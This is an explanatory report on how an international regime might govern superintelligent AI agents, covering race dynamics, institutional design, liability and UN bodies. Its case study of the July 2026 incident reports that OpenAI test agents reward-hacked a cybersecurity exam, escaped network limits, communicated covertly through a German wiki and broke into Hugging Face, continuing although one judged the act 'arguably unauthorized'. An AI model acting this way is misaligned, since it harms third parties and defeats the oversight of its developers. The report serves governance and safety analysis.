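# Designing an international regime to govern superintelligent AI agents

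## What an international regime for superintelligent agents would have to do

An international regime is the set of rules, bodies and procedures by which states govern one matter together. Civil aviation, nuclear energy and world trade each have one. Governments have not built one for AI agents more capable than people, though proposals go back several years and many borrow from these older regimes. To judge whether a borrowed institution would work, we first need to describe what the new regime would have to do.

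### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, though there is no generally agreed definition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) defines it similarly, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, networks or machines, with little human direction. A program that is told to repair a company's network, and then spends hours planning, running tools and checking its own results, is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question. Every agent runs on a trained model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and some developers publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Compute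 is the computing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

American official documents now use "super intelligence" in a much wider sense. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. A program that recommends films meets this definition. Existing statutes and contracts keep the old term, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*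 that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. The difference could cause real trouble in negotiations, because an American text about "super intelligence" may cover spam filters as well as systems more intelligent than the people who made them.

### Agents in late 2026

Agents' work on AI research is a good indication of their ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), recently estimated that the developer Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), professional forecasters at the AI Futures Project, converted this into a speed-up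 of 1.7 times due to AI. The figure surprised them because less than three months earlier their most aggressive model had given it a chance of under 4%.

All of them now think that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would effectively make it superintelligent.

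These forecasts depend heavily on one estimate about one company, and Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions to METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and many others are sceptical. Some doubts concern the effects of AI more than its ability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the point that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. That objection is strong for factories but much weaker for an agent that does its damage through networks, where nobody has to procure anything. Even Patel's date leaves only about four years, which is a short time for a treaty.

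### Why one state's rules are not enough

Even if a country writes excellent rules for its own developers, its banks and hospitals still share networks with agents that run abroad. For this reason, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even inside the state that adopts it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) had made the general argument earlier, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*: when an activity's effects cross borders, national rules collide, and lawmakers have little ability or will to control what their decisions do in other countries. A model that a state's own rules cover may also be stolen. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and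 maybe the weights.

Rivalry is a second problem. An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) credited the American lead partly to refusing "overly burdensome regulation". Critics of a halt reason the same way. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to the $53 billion that Alibaba had announced for its own pursuit of superintelligence.

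A simple game illustrates the worry. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race to build it. The payoffs are invented, and for now only their order matters. A state's best outcome is 4 and its worst is 0. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| No checking | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by pausing, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve it alone, because each side still gains by secretly breaking the promise.

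If inspectors have a two-in-three chance of detecting a secret programme early enough for the other side to resume racing, a state that cheats gets 1 when it is caught, because both sides then race, and 4 when it isn't. Its average payoff is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 4) = 2, while the state that kept its word averages 2/3.

| With checking | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2/3, 2 |
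| A races | 2, 2/3 | 1, 1 |

Against a rival that pauses, pausing is now the better choice, with a payoff of 3 against 2. More generally, if inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating brings 4 − 3p, so pausing is better once p exceeds one third. If inspection lowers each state's payoff by c, a joint pause brings 3 − c. No state has reason to join unless this is at least the 1 it would get from racing, so c cannot exceed 2. Inspection makes a joint pause stable once both states have joined, but it does not lead them to join, because racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, 1 against 2/3.

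*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gets both results from a much fuller model that also includes time. In its example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a secret sprint gets faster, and by month 24 the catch-up time has shrunk to 5.74 months. With less warning, deterring a cheat takes more monitoring, and after month 18.9 that monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The payoffs are assumptions and the calibration is illustrative, so these months are not forecasts. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, and leaves out the loss of security from letting a rival look inside one's laboratories. The mechanism is still plausible,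 and it is worrying because an agreement that is sound when signed can become unsound even if nobody cheats.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which reduces the gain from cheating (the 4 in the tables) as well as the chance of getting away with it.

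Roussel and colleagues challenge the first table. They argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would harm both the racer and its rival, and they allow the cost of that harm to exceed the value of winning. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. If governments rate the cost of catastrophe high enough, a lone racer does worse than a state in a joint pause, so each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. At a still higher cost, both pause even without that trust. In the model, the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other sees a chance to catch up and races. Opinion surveys are weak evidence for the 15% figure, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number as long as governments believe the danger is large. So far, their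 official statements give more space to the danger of falling behind.

The two-state game leaves out nearly every other country. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain, and that many societies cannot afford to develop advanced systems. A government with no frontier developer in its territory can regulate how its citizens use AI, but it has no such developer to license, inspect or order to stop. If agents developed elsewhere escape control, it bears the consequences like any other state.

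### The functions of a regime

States that want to agree on a joint pause, or on milder limits, and keep to the agreement need to begin with a shared account of the facts. Governments act on the dangers they perceive, so if one takes loss of control seriously and another thinks it a fable, they will weigh the costs and benefits of an agreement differently. In climate policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides a shared account. Ho and colleagues point out that 234 scientists drew on about 14,000 papers to write one of its assessments, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison.

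The regime would also need rules precise enough that a state can tell whether it has broken them. An agreement to "pause" means little until the parties agree which models it covers, at what level of compute or measured ability it applies, and whether it stops only the training of new models or also the running of old ones. Many governments would need help turning such rules into domestic law.

Someone must then detect breaches (p in the second table). The mildest method is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization goes further and checks whether states have adopted good rules and enforce them. Under the most intrusive method, inspectors would search for large data centres and enter them. Each step gives the parties more information but is harder to agree on.

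A finding loses its value if the response comes late. The inspectors in the example deterred cheating only because the other side heard in time, so a regime needs someone with the authority to declare a breach and trigger the response while there is still time to act. Enforcement is a separate difficulty. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) observes that most international organisations specify punishments and leave members to apply them, which works only if those members have their own reasons to do it. In the game, the punishment is a return to the race, which also hurts the punisher. Ho and colleagues suggest sanctions that would hurt the punisher less, such as cutting a state off from AI technology or computing resources, or refusing imports of AI from countries without certification. For decades, nuclear inspection has faced the question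 of whether a threatened penalty deters at all.

A regime has to share benefits, because states that are behind need a reason to accept a pause that would keep them behind, and states with no developer need a reason to take part at all. Koremenos and colleagues warn that the problem of dividing benefits is easy to miss in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative outcome, whereas real negotiators face many and argue over who gets the larger share.

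Finally, the rules have to change as the technology does. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from the early 2020s that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a developer could match a once-forbidden model after four years with a hundredth of the compute, well under a threshold that nobody had updated. Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe regulation in general as a cycle of identifying a problem, responding, supervising, enforcing and continually reassessing, and they complain that people notice only the written rules.

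Ho and colleagues described much of this early on, in a 2023 paper. They list eight functions: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, providing access to it, setting standards, helping to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They group these functions into four model institutions.

| Model institution | Task | Precedents | Main difficulty |
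|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | The climate panel | Politics; little research to draw on |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor | Civil aviation and nuclear energy agencies | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Build or buy advanced AI and spread access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
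| AI Safety Project | Run joint safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Access to company models; drawing experts away from developers |

None of the eight functions includes the power to make emergency decisions, and penalties appear only as possible incentives for joining. Ho and colleagues treated arms control between major powers as a "more distant case". That was reasonable in 2023, but it is doubtful if Lifland and colleagues are even roughly right. The four models also leave open whether one central body or several should do the work, and the new bodies of 2026 have made that choice more concrete.

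### Five choices of design

Koremenos and colleagues assume that states build institutions to further their own goals, and therefore see the differences between institutions as deliberate answers to particular problems. They define an institution broadly, as "explicit arrangements, negotiated among international actors", so a treaty with no staff counts as much as an organisation with a headquarters. They sort the differences between institutions under five headings.

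An agreement's membership is the set of states that join it. The United States and China could agree on a pause between themselves, or they could open it to every state. Ho and colleagues think that urgent risks may call for a small group of frontier states at first, even though this would make other countries harder to enlist later. An agreement's scope is the range of issues it covers. It might limit only the training of new frontier models, or also the use of agents in, say, military networks. Negotiators sometimes widen the scope to win consent, as they did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

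Centralisation concerns which tasks a single body performs. For example, one inspectorate could count the AI chips in every member's data centres, or each government could count its own and report the figures. Control is a separate question of who makes the decisions. Giving every state with a frontier developer a veto over orders to halt a training run would let the states that matter most block any action against them, but without a veto those states might not sign.

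Koremenos and colleagues include two kinds of provision under flexibility. An escape clause lets a member deal with a shock while the rules stay in place. A sunset clause requires members to renegotiate when a rule expires, such as an AI limit set in FLOP that lapsed after two years. Flexibility may be the hardest design choice to get right, because institutions seldom adjust promptly to shifts in power. Japan and Germany, for example, still lack permanent seats on the Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45. If a regime allocated votes by each state's share of frontier AI, the allocation could be out of date before the last state ratified the agreement.

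### What is new about agents

Existing institutions deal with states, firms and goods, and an AI agent is none of these. It has no assets to fine and no career to lose, so the law has to govern it through the people who train it, run it or supply its chips. Four features make even this indirect control difficult.

A model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. A government could not effectively recall an open-weight model, because anyone who wanted to keep a copy could do so. Ho and colleagues add that outsiders can sometimes clone a model by studying its outputs.

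Agents also work at machine speed. Gan's catch-up time, the time for answering a rival state's programme, is 12 months at the start of a pause, which is already short for diplomacy. An agent takes a step in seconds and many copies can act at once, so a council that must convene before it may order anything will mostly learn what agents have done after they have done it.

Customs checks and export licences work because goods cross a border. An agent can run in a data centre in one country, take instructions from someone in a second, and change files in a third without itself crossing a border. Each of the three governments sees part of the event and may have legal power over only that part. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, illustrated this difficulty.

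The fourth feature has the least precedent. Inspectors need to understand what they inspect, but a superintelligent agent may understand them better than they understand it. Roussel and colleagues list deception, manipulation and self-replication among the abilities that could cause people to lose control. An agent with those abilities might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Ho and colleagues suggest that AI-enabled monitoring could examine large training runs without revealing secrets. This may well help with today's models, but with stronger ones the inspectors would be trusting one AI to report honestly on another.

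### Four questions for any institution

These features and functions come down to four questions about any institution that someone proposes to extend to superintelligent agents.

- Whom does it bind? A treaty may bind states alone, while the developers, the owners of data centres and the people who hold the weights answer only to national law, or to none.
- What can it observe? Chips and buildings are easier to see than a file or a running agent.
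- How fast can it act, from the first sign of trouble to an order that somebody has to obey?
- What can it compel? Publishing a report, opening a door to inspectors and switching off a machine are very different powers, and few international bodies have ever held the last.

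## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the law that applied to it

In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing got onto the internet, which the test did not allow, and broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No one had told them to. The agents fell well short of superintelligence and the damage was limited. The case is still a good test of existing law, because OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing and Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were.

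### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to training runs in May. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system, and some reached the internet without permission. A team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who handled a later security incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that when a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test could continue.

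The test was a cybersecurity exam in which each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, first in an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then at Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, although it did not raise the score in this case.

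Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, about one every 22 seconds, and published a replay of them as *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but the agents needed only a few to succeed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent two and a half inside Hugging Face.

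Most of the dates below come from the companies' own accounts. The dates for the final shutdown come from *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert at OpenAI; the test continues |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI responds to an outage, rebuilds the affected system and restarts its tests |
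| 9–13 July | The agents attack, first through Modal and then at Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models, halts training, and finds a last version still running |

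Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, gaining access to some internal datasets and credentials. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company went to the local police before it knew who was responsible. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that the safety guardrails of commercial AI models blocked the forensic work, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. A regime that restricted open-weight models would have to give defenders another tool for forensic work.

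OpenAI's decisive alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a conference talk by OpenAI staff to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so found out that its own agents were the attackers. Hugging Face learned who was behind the attack because OpenAI came forward.

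OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have occurred. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranked it as the most severe activity of its kind that the company had found from its models. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had earlier turned a German programming wiki into a bulletin board for other agents. The agents left more than 15,000 edits on it in May and June. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nobody detected them until late August.

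### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly to assess evidence about AI, published a brief on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defined loss of control as the lack of any dependable way for people to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, explained that people may lose control when an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, is able to act on that goal, and runs in surroundings that do not stop it. Bengio added that all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory.

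The panel was confident that agents had bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It was also firm that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It was much more careful about the future. According to its page on *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations. It does note that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which matters for a treaty.

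The panel took its facts from the two companies' disclosures and from an investigation by METR, the evaluation organisation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR's investigation left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. The public and the panel rely largely on the companies for information on those subjects.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief presents a company's failure as a technical mystery and sets aside ordinary corporate liability. Nguyen and colleagues go further and see no evidence that anyone was unable to control these agents. OpenAI's own figures partly support the critics. When OpenAI repeated the test with its public product's setup and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.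 The company also estimates that its current monitoring, which it improved with hindsight, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The two readings are compatible. OpenAI ran powerful agents without safeguards that it already had, and the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI wanted. A court would naturally start with the company's decisions. The panel's concern becomes more important as agents improve, because a safeguard that would have stopped the July agents may fail against an agent that understands it and plans around it.

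### Liability when nobody intended the act

Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). That condition matters because the Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, obliges its members to punish people who enter a computer system intentionally and without right. It also makes companies liable when poor supervision lets an offence happen, but only if a "natural person" under the company's authority commits it, and an AI agent is not a natural person.

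One of the agents noted in its written reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then gave the goal as a reason to continue. If an employee had written this, it would be evidence of guilty knowledge in a criminal trial. But lawyers have no settled way of attributing that knowledge to OpenAI, whose staff had not read the reasoning at the time.

Civil law is more promising. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and somebody suffers damage as a result, whether or not the company intended it. Hugging Face could cite the warnings of May and June, the decision to resume testing in July, and the monitors that OpenAI used on other work but not on this test. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and that the staff who restarted the tests didn't yet understand the earlier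 signs. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to focus on these management decisions, and count 64 days between the first warning and the end of the last run. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries.

Product liability, which in many countries requires no proof of fault, fits the case less well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals, not companies, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. For this reason, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, recommends rules for the internal use of models. A treaty whose duties began only when a company sold a model would not have covered this one.

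### When a state answers for a private agent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments largely accept them as existing law. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The official acts of a state's own organs are attributable to it (Article 4), even when those organs disobey instructions (Article 7). A private company's act is attributable to the state only if the company was exercising governmental powers given to it by law (Article 5), the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or the state later adopts the act as its own (Article 11). The International Court of Justice read the control test strictly in the Nicaragua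 case of 1986. It held that arming and financing a rebel force did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses unless it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

On the public evidence, the July intrusion meets none of these conditions. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing indicates that the US government directed the test. If an intelligence agency had run the same agents, the intrusion would probably be attributed to the state, since under Article 7 the state could not avoid responsibility by showing that the agents had broken their orders.

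A state can also be at fault for what it fails to prevent. The classic case is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which arose after sulphur fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. It awarded compensation and prescribed controls on the smelter. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held more generally that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

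Lawyers call this due diligence. It requires reasonable effort, so a state that made that effort has not breached it, even if the harm happened anyway. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised in 2011 that measures that were once sufficient may stop being so as scientific knowledge grows. On this view, the United States had a fair defence over the German wiki, because no public evidence suggests that the US government knew. Its defence would be weaker for a similar event in 2027, because every government with a frontier developer has now been warned.

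The United States and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that they saw too little state practice to call due diligence a binding rule in cyberspace, and the UN's agreed norm on the subject is voluntary. The procedure is also very slow. Farmers near the Trail smelter complained in the 1920s, and the final award came in 1941.

### Notice and the power to halt

No treaty required OpenAI or the US government to inform an international body. By contrast, a convention that states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident requires prompt notice of any nuclear accident whose radiation could harm another country. The closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It is doubtful whether this covers a research model that nobody had put on the market. States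 have agreed on some incident channels since July, which are discussed later with the new bodies of 2026.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the event in its incident monitor under the title *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). An AI system wrote the summary, which, according to a notice on the page, does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

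No international agency had standing authority to order a halt to the attack either. The UN describes its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, as "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and its scientific panel only assesses evidence. The Security Council can bind states in some circumstances, but it met on the subject two months after the attack. In practice, Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, and OpenAI could switch them off.

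OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the relevant activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. At July's average pace, agents would take about 80 actions in that time. Thirty minutes is a big improvement on 64 days. A regime could set such deadlines for companies and check that they meet them, but it could not usefully give the first order to pause, because no diplomatic procedure is nearly that fast.

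### Three states, then no operator

Both companies in the July case are subject to American law, which made the case easier to handle. A harder case would be an agent that runs in a data centre in one country, is rented from a provider in another, and disables a hospital's records in a third.

The courts of the hospital's state would normally have jurisdiction over harm on its territory, but they would need foreign help to get the evidence and collect damages. The state that hosts the data centre can have the machines switched off, but may not know what they are running. The provider's state can order the provider to withdraw the agent, but can also argue that nothing harmful left its territory. Trail Smelter ties the duty to the territory that the harm comes from, which suggests the host state, but that seems a poor result if the host has only buildings and the provider's state has all the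 expertise. Article 47 of the Commission's articles lets the victim pursue each state responsible for the same wrongful act. However, the victim must first prove a breach by each, and the two governments can easily blame one another when each has only half the facts.

Suppose someone steals the weights, starts a copy on rented servers under a false name, and disappears. There is nobody to sue, and no company or agency whose conduct a court could attribute to a state. Due diligence still applies in a reduced form. A host state that knows nothing has probably breached nothing, but once another government tells it which machines are involved, it has to take reasonable steps to stop them. Someone must therefore find the machines first, and the events of 2026 suggest that this would be hard. Hugging Face could not name its attacker, and the German wiki carried thousands of edits for months, even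 though those agents had an operator with logs to search, which a stolen copy would not have.

### Proposed remedies

Some proposals would give agents a legal status of their own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for damage they cause. An agent with this status could own assets, carry insurance and be sued, as a company can. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system with rights to hold property and make contracts would have more to gain from peaceful dealings with people than from conflict.

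More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the Parliament's idea, and it went no further. One objection is that personhood would let companies avoid liability for harm, which Nguyen and colleagues also fear from talk of "rogue" agents. It is also unclear who the legal person would be when 700 copies act together, as Nguyen and colleagues report happened in the July attack. Superintelligent agents pose a worse problem, because the right to own property would give them a lawful way to acquire computing power and influence. Personhood also would not help against an agent in hiding, because the agent will not appear in court.

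Identification is a more modest remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes traceable identity among its principles for agents. In a typical design, a registry would record who operates each agent, and the agent would present a digital certificate whenever it used an outside service. Websites could refuse agents without a certificate, and a victim could look up the operator in minutes. This would help with honest operators and ordinary accidents, including most cases that involve three states. It would have helped less in July, when the agents used other people's credentials. If an agent steals an identity, a victim who checks the registry will start by accusing the wrong person.

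Registration would also let states borrow from the law of the sea. Every ship has a flag state, which must inspect it, control it and investigate serious accidents. If each agent had a flag, the operator's state would owe those duties wherever the agent ran, and the host and the provider's state could no longer each claim that the other was responsible. But states could compete for AI companies by offering undemanding registration, as some do for shipowners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, much of it for foreign owners.

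Under the same law, any state's warship may stop and board a ship with no nationality on the high seas. A treaty could similarly let any member shut down an unregistered agent. But unlike a ship on the high seas, an agent always runs on machines in some state's territory, so the rule would work only if members agreed in advance to act on one another's requests or to let other members act remotely.

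Strict liability makes an operator pay for damage whether or not the operator was careless. This removes the argument over what OpenAI's staff should have understood in June and gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. States have accepted strict liability for space objects. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite fell on northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. However, no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance.

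A missing operator cannot pay either, but the victim might still get some compensation. Under the international oil pollution regime, a fund financed by oil importers can compensate spill victims even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the victims prove that the oil came from a tanker. Frontier developers could finance a similar fund for damage by unidentified agents. It would pay for repairs at the hospital, but it would not stop the agent.

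To stop such an agent, governments have to act through things it cannot operate without. It may forge a certificate or avoid a registry, but it needs chips and electricity, and somebody owns the building that houses them. States could require data centres to verify their customers, keep records of large workloads and cut off a machine within minutes of a valid request from abroad. These measures do not require the agent's cooperation or knowledge of who operates it. They are weakest against small models that run on ordinary computers and agents that spread across thousands of hijacked machines. They also require nearly every country with large data centres to take part, since an agent could move to one that does not.

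## The United Nations: assembly, scientific panel and Security Council

Cutting off an agent that has no operator would require help from nearly every country with large data centres, and the United Nations has 193 member states. People often call for "the UN" to regulate AI without specifying which part of it they mean, but the UN Charter, its founding treaty of 1945, gives its organs very different powers.

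### What each organ can do

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. Resolutions pass by a simple majority, or by two-thirds on important questions. They are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the UN's budget, where they can bind members. The Assembly can also create new bodies and ask them for reports, but it cannot oblige a state to license its AI developers or a company to open its laboratory.

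The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two years each. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its strongest powers, which are in Chapter VII, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order economic sanctions or authorise force. Article 41 also lets it order states to interrupt "means of communication". The drafters had telegraph and radio in mind, but an order to disconnect a data centre would fit the words quite well. A government would have to carry out that order, because the Council cannot disconnect a data centre itself.

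A decision of this kind needs nine votes, and a permanent member can defeat it by voting "no" but not by abstaining. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, so seven elected members can block a text by abstaining. In practice, the veto causes far more trouble than such abstentions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* notes that critics complain the veto's increasing use has paralysed the Council over the wars in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine.

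Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, are separate organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. Each agency's treaty sets its powers over the states that have joined it.

| Organ | Votes needed | Effect of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommends; binds only on internal matters such as the budget |
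| Security Council | Nine of 15, with no permanent member against | Can bind all 193 members |
| Specialised agency | Whatever its own treaty requires | Binds its members as far as the treaty provides |

### The panel and the Dialogue

Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body of AI experts in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The advisers also considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to propose one yet. They thought it might become necessary if the risks of AI grew more serious and more concentrated.

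In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text that commits members to closer cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies that the advisers had recommended, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They write short briefs, such as the one on the Hugging Face intrusion, and a longer annual report that the founding resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's remit excludes military AI, and the panel has no right to demand documents from companies or governments. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United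 States and Paraguay against.

The panel has since presented a preliminary first report. Its purpose was to give governments a common base of evidence, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A critique in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argued that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

The panel's independence from companies is probably a bigger concern than its independence from governments. Governments appoint its members, but they have less control over it than over the climate panel, whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. The most important facts about frontier agents are in the developers' own logs, as they were after the July intrusion. A legal right to see those logs would give the panel access that stricter rules on members' conflicts of interest would not.

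The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. The Dialogue's formal product is only a summary by its co-chairs. Around the same time, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN specialised agency, launched a commission on AI with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. At its first meeting, the commission called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI.

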